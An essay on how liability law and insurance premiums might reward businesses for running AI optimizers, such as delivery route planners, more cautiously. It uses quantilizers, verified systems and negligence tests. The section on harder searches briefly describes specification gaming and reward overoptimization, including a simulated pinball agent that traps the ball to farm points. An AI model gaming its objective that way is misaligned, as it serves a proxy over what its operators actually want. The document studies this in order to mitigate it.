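# Liability and Insurance as Incentives for Cautious AI Optimization in Business Operations

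## Cautious optimization, liability and insurance in brief

Many businesses now let software decide which van goes where, how many people work a shift and how much stock a warehouse holds. Much of this software is an optimizer, which scores a very large number of possible plans against a stated objective and picks the highest scorer. A business can run an optimizer more cautiously by stopping short of the highest-scoring plan, or by accepting only plans proven to stay within set safety limits. This caution usually costs money, because the business turns down plans that look more profitable.

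Liability law and insurance might offset some of the cost of caution. Courts make businesses compensate people they harm, and insurers charge more to customers they expect to cause more harm. So if a cautious system causes fewer accidents, its owner should face fewer lawsuits and pay lower premiums. It is much less clear how often this happens in practice, or whether the savings are large enough to change what a business does.

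### A delivery company that counts parcels

A parcel company with 200 vans might use an AI system each night to divide the parcels among the vans, plan each driver's route and set the time slots that customers see. The owners want fuel bills to be low, customers to order again, drivers to stay with the company and nobody to be run over. Most of that is hard to measure by the next morning, so the engineers have the system maximize a single number, parcels delivered per hour. This number is a *proxy objective*, a measurable target that stands in for everything the owners care about.

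On most days parcels per hour is a decent proxy, because a plan with less unnecessary driving delivers more and burns less fuel. But the number also goes up when the plan leaves the driver no time to eat, assumes a free parking space at every door, or packs the last slots so tightly that the driver has to speed to meet them. A crash would lower the number, but crashes are so rare that they barely affect the average travel times a planner works from.

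Something similar happened in China, where the food delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me use algorithms to assign orders and set riders' deadlines. The magazine *Renwu* reported in 2020, after dozens of interviews, that riders sped and ran red lights to avoid fines for lateness, and that some recommended routes led against traffic or straight through walls (Sheehan and Du, *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, 2022).

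The evidence from other places is thinner. CUNY SPH's *NYC delivery workers injured at more than five times the national rate* (2026), a release from the City University of New York's public health school, reports that the surveyed workers blamed the apps' control over their pace. However, people who ride through city traffic all day would probably get hurt more often than most workers under any app. De Roeck (2026), in *Occupational road safety in last-mile delivery*, interviewed ten parcel van drivers in Belgium and held a focus group with 16 food couriers. The couriers were at risk while moving through traffic, and the parcel drivers mainly when they pulled over to stop and when they pulled back in. A plan with more stops per hour therefore exposes parcel drivers to that risk more often.

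Route data from Amazon suggest how much an objective based only on travel time misses. For a research contest in 2021, the company released thousands of routes that its drivers had driven. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, whose program won the top prize, compared 1,107 routes that Amazon rated highly with the fastest possible tours of the same stops. The drivers' tours were 12.9 percent longer on average, or roughly 23 extra minutes on three hours of driving. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) finds that the drivers' departures from the shortest tour are systematic. Safety can explain only part of the gap, because warehouse sorting and van loading also affect the order of stops. Contestants were asked for routes that a driver would consider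 convenient, efficient and safe, but *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the contest neglected the total cost of the route.

### Why a harder search makes things worse

Suppose each plan's score equals its real worth to the company plus an error that covers everything parcels per hour leaves out. If the planner compares ten plans, the top scorer is probably a good one, but if it compares ten million, the top scorer is more likely to have a big error in its favor, since that is one of the easier ways to reach the top. The plans with the missing lunch break and the imaginary parking space were always among the possibilities, and a wide search finds them and ranks them first.

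Wide searches also take very little computing time. In one second on a 2020 laptop, Cook and colleagues' program came within 0.004 percent of the fastest tour on average, on routes that typically have around 150 stops. So the quality of a single van's plan depends almost entirely on the objective.

The general pattern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target, is called Goodhart's law. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates it with work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimized against a learned proxy for human preferences and found that, past some point, more optimization lowered performance on a stricter measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage where increasing the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. For the parcel company, this would be the stage where one more parcel per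 hour costs more in crashes and resignations than it earns.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, deliberately produced the effect in three simulated tasks. In each, the full optimizer scored high on the proxy and low on the real goal. In a pinball game, for instance, a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely.

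Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They have general-purpose AI in mind and end with loss of human control, which is a long way from anything a route planner could bring about. The narrower point does carry over to vans. Parcels per hour can go on rising on both sides of the turning point, so the company cannot read off from the score which side it is on. (If the proxy's errors are small, of course, a harder search simply gives better plans, which is why companies buy optimizers in the first place.)

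### Two ways to hold back

The obvious remedy is to repair the proxy. In July 2026 a delivery app in parts of Suzhou began extending riders' deadlines by the time they spend at red lights, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). *New rules for food delivery sector* (Cheng, 2025) describes a recommended national standard under which delivery-time formulas should count road conditions, weather, simultaneous orders and buildings without elevators. Repairs like these help, but somebody has to notice the harm and act on it first. *Renwu* had written about riders running red lights almost six years before the change in Suzhou.

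*Mild optimization*, in which the system deliberately stops short of the highest-scoring plan, is meant to guard against omissions that nobody has noticed yet. One well-defined version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. For the parcel company, the system could gather 1,000 plans of the kind that experienced dispatchers make, rank them by parcels per hour, and pick one at random from the top 100. Freak plans are rare in the pool, and the random draw prevents the system from singling one out because it scores best. Taylor also proved a limit on how much expected harm this method can add to that of the dispatchers' own plans.

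An average plan from the top 100 delivers fewer parcels than the best of the 1,000, and probably far fewer than some plan no dispatcher would have thought of. MIRI acknowledges that the method reduces benefits along with risks. Carey's quantilizers beat the full optimizers on the real goal in all three tasks, but in two of them they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players.

Regulators have already called for something similar to mild optimization but cruder. In July 2021 seven Chinese government bodies told delivery platforms to replace the "strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one that has looser time limits. According to Sheehan and Du, Meituan later stated in an official filing that it shows customers the longest of four estimated delivery times.

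A *verified system* comes with a proof that it meets a stated safety requirement, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes building one from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, which for the vans includes roads, travel times by hour and how tired drivers get. The safety specification sets the requirements, for example that no driver works more than nine hours and that fewer than one shift in 10,000 requires speeding to finish on time. The verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification and produces a certificate that an outsider can audit.

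Testing alone gives weaker assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. If other motorists start to drive more aggressively around it, the figure no longer holds. A proof can also fall short if nobody wrote down the right requirement. A certificate about working hours, for example, would still be correct if the vans blocked the cycle lane at every stop. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?").

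Verification reduces performance because a world model that supports a guarantee has to err on the pessimistic side. As a result, the company drops plans that would very likely have been fine because nobody can prove it.

A company's *performance gap* is the money it forgoes each year by running the cautious system. A small Brazilian case illustrates this kind of trade-off, although its caution comes from a safety term in the objective. *Planning routes in road freight minimizing logistical costs and accident risks* (Bilato, Rocco and de Azevedo, 2022) routes three trucks through nine cities, weighing expected accident costs alongside fuel and tolls. A modest weight on safety raised fuel and tolls from 730 to 834 reais, about 14 percent, and cut expected accident costs from 3,832 to 3,175 reais, about 17 percent. The saving is several times the extra spending, but the accident figures look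 much too high. One leg carries a 1.9 percent chance of an accident per trip, which would mean four or five accidents a year for a truck that drove it every working day. If the risks were a tenth as large, the saving would be about 66 reais, which would not cover the extra fuel and tolls.

### Lawsuits, premiums and who pays

A *tort* is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the victim can sue for money. If one of the vans hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver and usually also the company, because the driver was at work. The cyclist normally has to show negligence, meaning that someone took less care than a reasonable person would have. If a driver is injured on the job in the United States, workers' compensation insurance usually pays regardless of fault, and in return the driver generally cannot sue the employer.

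A lawsuit over a crash can lead a company to change its delivery deadlines. In 1989 a Domino's driver crashed into Jean Kinder's car in St. Louis, and Kinder blamed the chain's promise to deliver pizza within 30 minutes. In December 1993 a jury awarded her $750,000 for her injuries and $78 million in punitive damages. Domino's dropped the promise within days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Award Ends Domino’s 30-Minute Delivery Pledge*. It had kept the promise after a $2.8 million settlement earlier that year over a death in Indiana. Kinder, who had testified that the driver ran a red light while he testified that she did, later settled for an unknown amount, which Deseret News' *Domino's OKs settlement with woman* reported was "far less" than the award. In China, the delivery company Ele.me gave one dead rider's family 2,000 yuan, about $310. A payment that small gives a company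 almost no financial reason to loosen a deadline.

Few companies want to face a $78 million verdict alone. Under a liability policy, the company pays a premium each year, and the insurer pays the damages and the lawyers when somebody sues. The premium starts from the *expected loss*. Suppose the 200 vans cause 40 crashes a year at an average of $30,000 each, or $1.2 million. The company pays the first part of every claim itself, called the *deductible*. With a deductible of $5,000, the company expects to pay $200,000 a year and the insurer $1 million. The insurer then adds a *loading* for expenses, profit and uncertainty. A 30 percent loading brings the premium to $1.3 million. The company also pays any part of a claim above the policy's *limit*.

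Insurance weakens the incentive that the lawsuit created. Once an insurer pays five sixths of the cost of the average crash, the company has less reason to leave slack in its schedules, a problem known as *moral hazard*. Insurers also face *adverse selection*. If they cannot see how aggressive each company's planner is, they have to charge careful and reckless fleets the same price. Careful fleets then find cover too expensive and buy as little as the law allows, while reckless ones buy plenty, which drives up the price.

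Insurers may well recognize that delivery schedules contribute to injuries. In *The Worst Mile*, a report on Amazon's delivery contractors by the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, a major workers' compensation insurer joins drivers and contractors in blaming delivery quotas for unsafe work. The coalition is not neutral, but the insurer pays for the injuries. Even so, recognizing the connection does not mean that insurers account for it in their premiums.

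Suppose the parcel company switches to a mild optimizer that prevents 10 of its 40 crashes. The people who would have been hit gain the most, but the expected financial loss also falls by $300,000 a year. *A Two-Phase Safe Vehicle Routing and Scheduling Problem* (2017) predicts that safer routes will save money for both fleet owners and insurers. Here, the company saves only $50,000 in deductibles, and the insurer keeps the other $250,000 unless it lowers the premium. The company also bears the whole performance gap. Can courts and insurers return enough of the benefit to the company to make the cautious planner worth running?

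## How large a saving would change a firm's choice

A profit-seeking company will choose the cautious system if the harm it avoids saves it more money than the performance gap costs. The savings come from three places. The premium may fall. So may *retained losses*, the part of its losses that a company pays itself through deductibles, excluded claims and amounts above the policy limit. Caution may also win business, for example from a supermarket chain that only hires carriers with good safety records, or persuade a bank to lend more cheaply. Subtracting the yearly profit under one system from the profit under the other gives the condition for choosing caution:

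*G* < *dP* + *R* + *B*

Here *G* is the performance gap, *P* is the premium under the aggressive system, *d* is the discount for caution as a fraction of that premium, *R* is the fall in retained losses, and *B* is the yearly value of the extra contracts and cheaper loans. The break-even discount is *d* = (*G* − *R* − *B*) / *P*.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for AI agents that edit code or databases. Automation is acceptable if its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. That test is for deciding whether to automate at all, whereas the parcel company has already automated and is deciding how hard to optimize.

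The condition includes the cyclist's injury only as a cost to the company. If the cyclist never sues, or the company could not pay, the condition leaves out the harm.

### A parcel company and a wholesaler

Suppose the parcel company were larger, with about 1,230 vans. (All the figures in this example are hypothetical.) At the same rate per van as before, its liability premium would be $8 million a year. The cautious planner has a performance gap of $2.7 million a year. If the company uses it, the insurer gives a 15 percent discount, worth $1.2 million, and retained losses fall by $0.6 million. The company saves $1.8 million but gives up $2.7 million, so it ends up $0.9 million a year worse off.

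The break-even discount is (2.7 − 0.6) / 8, or about 26 percent, which may be more than the insurer can afford. The mild optimizer in the earlier example prevented a quarter of all crashes. If this one does the same and the insurer passes on all its savings, the discount is 25 percent and the company is still $0.1 million short of breaking even.

New contracts could make up the $0.9 million difference, but at a profit margin of 5 percent they would have to bring in $18 million of extra revenue. ATRI (2026), the US trucking industry's research institute, reports average operating margins below 1 percent for truckload carriers, and at 1 percent the company would need $90 million. But customers may become more willing to pay for safety. In May 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed state negligence claims against freight brokers that hire unsafe carriers, which gives brokers a reason to look for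 careful ones.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an optimizer to decide how much stock to order. Running it cautiously also costs $2.7 million a year, but bad stock orders rarely injure anyone, and the wholesaler's liability premium is only $0.4 million. Even if the insurer charged nothing for the policy and retained losses fell by $0.6 million, as they did at the parcel company, the wholesaler would save $1 million, which is $1.7 million less than running the optimizer cautiously would cost.

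No discount can exceed the premium. The realistic ceiling is lower still, because the premium also pays for the insurer's expenses and for accidents that have nothing to do with the optimizer, such as a visitor slipping in the warehouse. So the incentive is strongest in businesses where liability is a large share of costs and caution gives up little performance. (An insurer that refuses cover altogether can push much harder than one that offers a discount.)

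### Turning caution up gradually

So far the parcel company has had to choose between two planners, but many optimizers have an adjustable setting. *Resilient Routing* (2026) describes a simple one for avoiding congestion. The planner multiplies the length of each road by 1 + λ × risk, where risk is the predicted congestion on that road, and then looks for the shortest route. With λ at 0.5, ten kilometers of road with a risk of 0.4 count as twelve. With λ at zero, the planner ignores congestion and looks for the ordinary shortest route.

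A quantilizer can also be tuned, since a random pick from the top 100 of 1,000 plans is more cautious than one from the top 10. Mapping the trade-off need not take long, at least for a small fleet. Bilato and colleagues solved their three-truck problem at 20 different safety weights in 44 seconds.

With a setting like this, the company should keep adding caution as long as the next bit saves more than it costs. If *G*(*s*) is the performance gap at caution level *s* and *S*(*s*) is the total saving, the best setting is where *G*′(*s*) = *S*′(*s*).

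A small amount of caution often costs little, because many plans usually score almost as well as an optimizer's best one. Suppose the parcel company's gap grows with the square of its caution *s*, as 2.7*s*² million dollars, while its savings grow in proportion to *s*, as 1.8*s* million dollars. At *s* = 1 these are the figures from before, and caution loses $0.9 million a year. At *s* = 1/3 the gap is only $0.3 million and the saving is $0.6 million, so the company that rejected the full cautious planner would earn an extra $0.3 million a year by going a third of the way.

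This works only if the discount rises with the setting. If the insurer gives a 15 percent discount for full caution and nothing for less, the company gains only the reduction in retained losses from a partial move. Its best setting is then *s* = 1/9, which earns it about $33,000 a year. A verified system is harder to adjust this way, because a proof either holds or it doesn't. The company can still tune the safety specification, for instance by allowing speeding in one shift in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000.

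Caution can also vary from one decision to the next. Xu and colleagues derive the rule that a company should review or block an agent's action when the expected claim avoided is at least as large as the extra cost of doing so. When they applied controls of this kind to 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases fell by 72 percent. They calculated losses using rules that assign a dollar value to each kind of mistake, so no insurer has yet seen such a saving in its claims.

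### What liability costs in different industries

For the average business, the sums at stake are small. RIMS, an association of risk managers, surveys its members' *total cost of risk*, which O'Rourke (2017), in *Total Cost of Risk Declines Again*, defines as insurance, retained losses and the running costs of the risk management department. The average in 2018 was $9.95 per $1,000 of revenue, including property insurance and workers' compensation (Insurance Journal, 2019). A 15 percent cut in that total would pay for a performance gap of 0.15 percent of revenue. Liability has become more expensive since then. McKnight and Hinton (2023), in *Tort Costs for Small Businesses*, estimate that it cost US businesses $6.79 per $1,000 of revenue in 2020 and $7.63 in 2021. Verisk's *Limited catastrophe impacts supported P&C underwriting profitability* reports that US commercial insurance spending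 fell relative to industrial output in 2025, but that fall may not have reversed the earlier rises. Even if the total cost of risk had doubled since 2018, a 15 percent cut would pay for a gap of only 0.3 percent of revenue.

Industries differ widely, though. McKnight and Hinton also break down the 2021 liability costs of smaller firms by industry, counting both insurance and the losses that the firms bore themselves. These are their figures per $1,000 of revenue:

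| Industry | All firms under $10m revenue | Firms with $5m to $9.9m revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Transport, telecoms and utilities | $47.32 | $19.46 |
| Construction | $30.77 | $13.91 |
| Services | $24.93 | $10.56 |
| Retail | $8.82 | $3.81 |
| Manufacturing | $6.30 | $3.49 |
| Wholesale | $4.51 | $2.55 |

The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which published the study, campaigns to limit lawsuits and so has an interest in high totals. That interest matters less for comparisons between industries. Liability costs relative to revenue are about ten times as high for small transport and utility firms as for small wholesalers. Larger firms pay less relative to revenue, with an average of $4.75 across all industries for firms with revenue above $50 million.

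Within transport, trucking has especially high liability costs. *Tort Costs in America* (McKnight, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), a study for the same institute, puts them at $25 per $1,000 of revenue in the state with the lowest costs, compared with about $1 for commercial vehicles in all other industries. According to the study, bringing every state down to these levels would cut the national total by 40 percent for trucking and 46 percent for the other vehicles, which implies national averages of roughly $42 and $2.

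Truckers' own figures are similar. Liability and cargo premiums averaged 10.6 cents a mile in 2025, or about 4.5 percent of the $2.336 a mile it cost to run a truck, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026). Small fleets pay the most. In 2024, fleets of 5 to 25 trucks paid an average of 20.3 cents a mile, while fleets of more than 1,000 paid 6.6 cents, according to FreightWaves' *ATRI documents big jump in insurance premiums*. The small fleets spent nearly 5 percent of their revenue on insurance, according to *Truck Crash Rates Are Down. So Why Do Insurance Costs Keep Rising?* (Lockridge, 2026).

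The two hypothetical companies fit these figures reasonably well. If each has revenue of $160 million, the parcel company's premium is 5 percent of revenue and the wholesaler's is 0.25 percent.

Large fleets, however, keep much of their risk, so less of their incentive comes from premiums. In 2025, fleets with more than 1,000 trucks paid 7.6 cents a mile in premiums, 5.4 cents in deductibles and self-insured losses, and 3.6 cents in litigation expenses. More than half of their liability cost was therefore outside premiums. When such a fleet has fewer crashes, that part of its cost falls immediately, whether or not its insurer knows why.

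Suppose the parcel company's costs were split like a large trucking fleet's. If a quarter fewer crashes saves it $0.6 million in retained losses, those losses must be about $2.4 million, which makes $10.4 million with the premium. Under the fleet's split, that would be $4.8 million in premiums and $5.6 million in retained losses and litigation. The 15 percent discount would then save $0.7 million, and the reduction in crashes would save $1.4 million in retained costs. Caution would still leave the company $0.6 million worse off, compared with $0.9 million under the original split.

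Bigger deductibles might therefore encourage more caution than bigger discounts would. ATRI (2026) found that fleets which retained more risk in their primary layer of cover had lower combined premiums and losses, regardless of fleet size. It attributes this to both lower premiums and more aggressive safety measures. But fleets that already expect few crashes have the most to gain from a high deductible, so the pattern may partly arise because those fleets are more likely to choose one.

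Other ways of preventing crashes can also reduce the saving from a cautious planner. Lockridge reports that six safety technologies were associated with lower liability losses per mile, with the strongest association for forward collision warning. If a warning system prevents the same crashes without slowing the vans down, a sensible company will buy that first. The planner then has fewer crashes left to prevent, so it saves the company less.

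### What caution costs in practice

Small differences in speed are worth a lot of money to a delivery company. *Physics-aware Truck and Drone Delivery Planning Using Optimization & Machine Learning* (2025) estimates that cutting delivery time by 1.92 percent would save Amazon more than $200,000 a day, or about $6 per driver, assuming each hour a truck is on the road costs $90.78. Neither planner in the paper is cautious, but the estimate helps show how large the parcel company's gap is. A gap of $2.7 million a year is about $7 per van per working day, which pays for less than five minutes on the road at that hourly rate. If the cautious planner gives every driver a ten-minute break that the aggressive one leaves out, the gap could easily be twice as large.

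Truck drivers' rest rules allow a direct measurement because they are safety limits that the route planner has to obey. In *Hours of Service Regulations in Road Freight Transport*, Goel and Vidal (2014) ran one optimizer on the same simulated delivery problems under different countries' rules, then estimated accident risk from the drivers' schedules with a fatigue calculator. The strictest version of the European Union's rules required 3.4 percent more distance than Canada's, and the estimated accident risk was about 6 percent lower.

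Results vary widely around this average. In one group of eight problems, Goel and Vidal's results show a distance gap of about 14 percent for a 15 percent reduction in risk. A company can't assume that a published average applies to its own routes.

American trucking firms probably would not recover a gap of 3.4 percent through lower liability costs. If running costs rise in line with distance, the stricter rules cost nearly 8 cents a mile. The largest fleets spend 16.6 cents a mile on premiums, retained losses and litigation, and a 6 percent saving on that is about 1 cent, roughly an eighth of the gap. The saving would probably still fall well short if only half of a truck's costs depended on distance, or if tired drivers caused unusually expensive crashes.

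Other limits are much cheaper. *New Research Adds to Hours of Service Mix* (Patton, 2013) describes a separate study by Goel and Vidal of the rest rules that the United States introduced that year. They estimated that the rules would reduce accident risk by up to 2 percent and raise costs by less than 0.2 percent. At the 2025 figures for large fleets, a company would save at most 0.3 cents a mile and spend at most 0.5 cents, so it might just about break even. Other forecasters expected far higher costs. The economist Noël Perry, for example, put the effect on the industry at 2 to 3 percent.

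Such disagreements arise partly because people differ on how well they expect companies to adapt. US regulators considered cutting the daily driving limit from 11 hours to 10 or 9, but could not show that the added safety justified the lost productivity. Goel (2013), in *Hours of service regulations in the United States*, objects that the regulators overestimated the cost, partly because they ignored that carriers could use optimization to rearrange their routes. In Goel's simulations, the safety benefit of shorter limits was of the same order of magnitude as the added operating costs. However, that benefit goes to everyone on the road. A trucking company receives only the part that lowers its own claims and premiums, so a rule that roughly breaks even for society would still lose the company money.

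Caution sometimes takes no extra time. In a case study in *A Two-Phase Safe Vehicle Routing and Scheduling Problem*, the route with the lowest crash risk for a 3 a.m. start was also the fastest, though not the shortest. For a midnight start, the safest route was slower. A planner that compares the safest and fastest routes before each trip can choose the safest when it adds little or no time.

The gap may also widen as AI improves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it, so deploying unverified systems becomes rational for individual firms. They want liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare disasters. They base their argument on a theoretical model of the whole economy. For the parcel company, a better aggressive planner raises *G* every year, while *dP* stays the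 same unless liability costs grow too. Cheaper verification would narrow the gap.

### A saving in another department's budget

A cautious setting that saves the company money may still cost the person who chooses it. Suppose the parcel company's insurer raises its discount to 40 percent. The premium falls by $3.2 million and retained losses by $0.6 million, so the cautious planner now leaves the company $1.1 million a year better off. But the operations department bears the whole $2.7 million gap, because its vans deliver fewer parcels per hour. The premium comes out of the insurance budget, and the legal bills may come out of a third. An operations manager whose bonus depends on parcels per hour will lose money by choosing the cautious planner.

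Total cost of risk combines the premium and retained losses in one number but leaves out the performance gap. The risk manager can see what caution saves and the operations manager can see what it costs, so someone above both of them has to compare the two. RIMS's averages don't show how often companies get this comparison wrong, because they add up the costs without regard to who in the firm controls them.

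The saving can be hard to see even in the right budget. ATRI found that trucking's liability premiums rose 18.6 percent per mile from 2021 to 2024 while crash rates fell 2.6 percent, because claims became more expensive. A fleet that earned a 15 percent discount over those years would still have paid about 1 percent more per mile than at the start. The discount would have saved money, but the manager who slowed the trucks down to earn it could not have shown a lower bill. Changes in coverage make the comparison harder still. CCJ's *Fleets paying more for less insurance coverage* notes that many fleets keep the same coverage limits while driving more miles, so each mile has less protection.

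Charging each depot for its own crashes would work poorly, because a single depot has too few of them. A depot with 50 vans would expect about ten crashes a year, and chance alone would typically move that number by about three in either direction. A planner that prevents a quarter of them would prevent two or three, which nobody could distinguish from chance after one year. Across all 1,230 vans, the company expects about 246 crashes a year, which chance would typically move by about 16, and the planner would prevent around 60. The company would do better to charge premiums and claims to the operations department as a whole, and to lower the department's target for parcels per hour by as much as the cautious planner is expected to slow deliveries.

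## When tort law makes aggressive optimization costly

A cautious planner lowers a company's premiums and retained losses only if an aggressive one would have led to more claims. The savings therefore depend on *tort exposure*, the damages and legal costs a company can expect to pay for harming people. A parcel company has high tort exposure because a crash leaves an injured person, a van marked with the company's name and often a driver who broke a traffic rule, whereas many other harms from an optimizer cost its owner nothing.

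Most crash victims don't need to mention the planner in their claims. The company is usually liable for its drivers' negligence, under a rule called *vicarious liability*, so a cyclist hit by a driver who ran a red light doesn't have to explain why the driver was in a hurry. In these cases, the cautious planner saves money simply because it leads to fewer crashes. The planner's design matters in court when vicarious liability doesn't apply, typically because the driver is an independent contractor, or when the victim's lawyers want to show that management was also at fault.

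### What a reasonable company would do

The victim then has to show that the company itself was negligent in how it planned the work. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge full of flour broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of the missing precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, times the loss it would cause, *L*. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

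*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours.

For the parcel company with 1,230 vans, the burden of using the cautious planner is the performance gap of $2.7 million a year. The planner would prevent about 62 crashes a year at $30,000 each, or about $1.8 million of harm. Full caution costs more than the harm it prevents, so under Hand's test the company can turn it down without being negligent.

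But the victim's lawyer chooses which missing precaution to sue over, and would pick a cheaper one. Going a third of the way toward the cautious planner costs $0.3 million and, if crashes fall in proportion, prevents about $0.6 million of harm. A company that runs its planner with no caution therefore fails the test.

Strictly, $30,000 is also the wrong figure for *L*, because it is what the average crash costs the company and its insurer, whereas Hand's test counts the victims' whole loss. Some victims never claim, and others settle for less than they lost. If the true harm averages $60,000 per crash, the full switch prevents $3.7 million of harm for $2.7 million. The company is then negligent for refusing the switch, even though making it would lose the company money.

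Real trials are much vaguer than this. American judges usually ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done, without giving them a formula. The harm must also be foreseeable, which is a problem for mild optimization because its main purpose is to prevent harms that nobody has thought of. A crash caused by a rushed schedule is easy to foresee, and courts generally care more about the kind of harm than the exact chain of events. But if a planner hurts people in a new way, the company can argue that it had no reason to expect this. Negligence law then gives little reward to a competitor that guarded against surprises in general.

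A company can't fully defend itself by showing that its whole industry plans the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

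Industry custom still counts as evidence, but there is little established custom for optimizers. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball notes that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software developers because the standard of care is hard to define. Other companies' practices might help a victim. For example, Meituan shows customers the longest of four estimated delivery times, which suggests that a big delivery company can operate with looser deadlines.

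### Could a milder planner be the safer design?

If the parcel company bought its planner, the cyclist might also sue the vendor for selling a defective product. American courts once held manufacturers strictly liable for bad designs, but Ball's Hyperdimensional essay points out that influential 1998 guidance from the American Law Institute moved the test closer to negligence. Under that guidance, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

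A milder optimizer could be that alternative design. If the planner has an adjustable risk setting, the safer design is the same program with a different setting, so the vendor can hardly claim that nobody could have built it. The vendor would instead argue that the milder version is much less useful, with the performance gap as its main evidence. A verified system is harder to propose as an alternative, because the victim's expert might have to show that a good enough world model of the city's traffic existed at the time.

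Suppose the vendor offered the cautious setting and the parcel company switched it off. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing bus hit a school bus driver in a bus yard. The manufacturer sold a back-up alarm as an option, but the bus company had declined it because of the noise. New York's highest court sided with the manufacturer on this point, reasoning that a knowledgeable buyer can be better placed to weigh such a risk. An injured driver generally can't sue the employer who made that choice either, so the driver may have no one to sue over the missing safety feature.

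U.S. law is also unsettled on whether software counts as a product. Ball describes a "liability wall" around software, with a few exceptions. In one, courts have allowed crash victims and their families to sue over the design of a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which at least shows that a pure software feature can lead to a claim for physical injury.

### Paying for every crash

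Under *strict liability*, the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. American courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed why the choice of rule affects how much of an activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it.

Vicarious liability aside, if the parcel company takes all reasonable care, each van still causes 0.15 crashes a year, at an average annual cost of $4,500 per van. Under negligence, the victims bear that cost, so the company will keep a van that earns $3,000 a year before crash costs. Under strict liability, the same van loses $1,500 a year, so the company will sell it.

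This difference matters for optimizers because they decide how much to do. A planner may send a van out a second time for one forgotten parcel, or offer one-hour slots that double the driving in a suburb. In a negligence case, a court will look at how the driver drove and perhaps at how tight the schedule was, but it will rarely ask whether the trip was worth making. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm the trip causes, so it has a reason to weigh that expected cost before sending the van, even if no court examines the decision. Vicarious liability has some of the same effect, since it makes the company pay however carefully it planned, but only when the driver was at fault.

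### Harms that don't turn into claims

Tort law mostly doesn't compensate *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money without any injury or property damage. After part of a building collapsed on Madison Avenue in 1997 and the city closed the surrounding streets, a delicatessen sued the building's owners for five weeks of lost business. New York's highest court rejected the claim in 2001. Shops that lose customers because the parcel company's vans block their street every morning would have a similar problem. The wholesaler faces almost no tort liability for its optimizer's decisions. If the optimizer runs stock too low, customers may have a claim under their contracts, but people further down the supply chain usually can't sue.

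Drivers are among the people most endangered by an aggressive schedule. As employees, they get workers' compensation, which typically covers medical bills and around two-thirds of lost wages but nothing for pain. The company pays for these injuries through its premiums, but it pays less than the full cost of the harm, and nobody has to establish whether the schedule was reasonable. In many states, a driver who works for a delivery contractor can sue the larger company whose software planned the route, but must prove fault.

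Other harms are spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If the vans add a minute to everyone's commute, no commuter has a claim worth a lawyer's time. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists structural harms and very indirect causes among the things that liability cannot realistically address. Weil, a law professor who otherwise wants liability at the center of AI governance, gives the example of an AI lab that publishes details of its model, which helps its rivals catch up and so pushes the leaders to be less careful. Similarly, if one delivery company promises parcels within the hour and its competitors speed up to match, people hit by the competitors' vans can't sue the first company.

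Proving causation may be the hardest part of a direct claim against the planner. A civil claimant usually has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the injury. The aggressive planner causes about 62 of the company's 246 crashes, so without other evidence, the chance that it caused any particular crash is about 25 percent. Every victim who relies on that figure alone loses, because it is below 50 percent. The planner would have to more than double the number of crashes before a victim could win on such a figure. A victim can do better with evidence about the individual shift, such as a log showing that the driver could only have finished on time by speeding.

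### Lawsuits over routes and deadlines

Rulings that blame an injury on the objective a company gave its planner are hard to find. The closest cases concern navigation or control over drivers. In 2009, a car hit Lauren Rosenberg in Utah while she was following Google's walking directions along a highway. She sued Google, and in 2011 a Utah court dismissed the claim, holding that Google owed her no duty. Philip Paxson's family sued Google in 2023 after he followed its directions in North Carolina and drove off a bridge that had collapsed years earlier. That complaint is about an outdated map, which a planner would have followed whatever its objective.

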